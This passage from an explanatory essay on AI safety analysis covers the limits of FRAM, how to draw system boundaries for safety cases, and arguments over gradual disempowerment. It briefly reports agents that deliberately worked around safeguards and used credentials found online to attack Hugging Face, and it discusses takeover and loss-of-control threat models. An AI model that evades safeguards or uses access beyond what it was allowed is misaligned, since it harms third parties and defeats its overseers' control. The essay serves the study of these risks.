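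The study does not show that any of these problems exists at a particular company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the study relied on public documents, which describe how they are supposed to work. A gap in the documents may only mean that a company has not published something. The researchers did not rank the dangers because they had no data on how often they occur, and they acknowledge that other analysts could draw the map differently. They also used language models to suggest possible scenarios and connections, so their list is neither complete nor free of the models' biases.

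FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job under imperfect conditions, so it is a poor guide to an agent that deliberately works around its safeguards, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A company would still need adversarial tests, in which people or other agents try to defeat the controls.

### Where to draw the boundary

The first step in any such analysis is to decide what belongs to the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes this as drawing a boundary around the parts of the world the designer is responsible for, usually the parts the designer controls. If the boundary is too small, the safety case leaves out risks the designer should have dealt with, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks that nobody in the organisation can change.

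*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, proposes a whole-system approach. Long, a doctoral student in a safety research group there, is more doubtful about applying established methods to advanced AI. A safety case usually covers a stated environment and intended uses, not deliberate misuse. Long argues that anyone who tries to make such a case for advanced AI immediately meets unsolved scientific questions, the same ones that researchers in agent foundations study.

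The attack on Hugging Face shows why the choice is difficult. Autio (2026) asks in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* whether "the agent" in that incident was the model's weights, one running copy, the whole communicating group, or an organisation of people and models. Each answer suggests a different remedy. An assessor who looks at one copy might recommend better training, while one who looks at the group might cut off the message board. An assessor who looks at the whole company would also ask why its leaders did not understand the early warnings.

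OpenAI could not have been expected to secure the Hugging Face credentials that its agents found online, so a system boundary that included them would be too large. But OpenAI could have prevented its agents from reaching the internet. A good boundary can therefore exclude an outside weakness while still including the connection through which agents might exploit it.

*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI loss of control named after Nancy Leveson's book on safety engineering, suggests that analysts can study the parts of one system, then draw a larger boundary around several related systems. This is better than relying on a single boundary, but someone still needs access to everything inside the larger one. The start-up with three suppliers can inspect its own software, yet it may not know when a supplier changes a model. In a network without an owner, nobody has enough control for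 the usual definition of a system boundary to work.

Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to the AI company and the losses that mattered to it. They left harm to society as a whole for a separate analysis, because including it would have made theirs too vague to produce useful requirements. That limit was sensible for studying a coding agent, but it excludes harm that builds up across many organisations.

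### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society without a sudden takeover by AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how this might happen. AI replaces workers and takes over economic decisions, so the economy depends less on people. AI also produces more of the culture that shapes what people want and believe. Governments may rely on AI too, becoming more efficient but leaving citizens less say. Institutions could slowly stop serving human interests, and people might be unable to reverse the change.

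Gradual loss of control could happen without any single company behaving badly. A bank might use AI to approve loans, a publisher to write articles and a ministry to draft regulations. Each system could have a sound safety case and do just what its owner wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. Much of the work to reduce this risk would have to happen outside AI companies, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

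The main reply is that a slow danger leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts gradual disempowerment with an AI takeover or a coup by people using AI, either of which might become obvious too late to stop. People could study gradual disempowerment as it developed and, if AI was not severely misaligned, use AI to help them respond. Handing decisions to aligned AI might increase people's effective control, because AI could handle complex problems better than human leaders.

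The reply also questions whether people would lose their influence over culture. If they still had much more money than AI systems, they would decide what culture to pay for, even if AI produced most of it. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, which would encourage others to choose more carefully. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects economic power to become much more concentrated, but among people. Jedlička adds that accounts of a smooth decline leave out strikes, protests and other organised opposition, which could slow or reverse the decline.

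These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but they depend on most people keeping enough money or political power to act. If a small group owned most of the economy, it could stay in control while everyone else lost influence. A slow change can also be hard to oppose when each step is useful and the people who benefit from it resist reversing it. People would have to notice the overall trend early, from figures such as workers' share of national income. A developer's risk report or a deployment's safety case would not normally include such figures.
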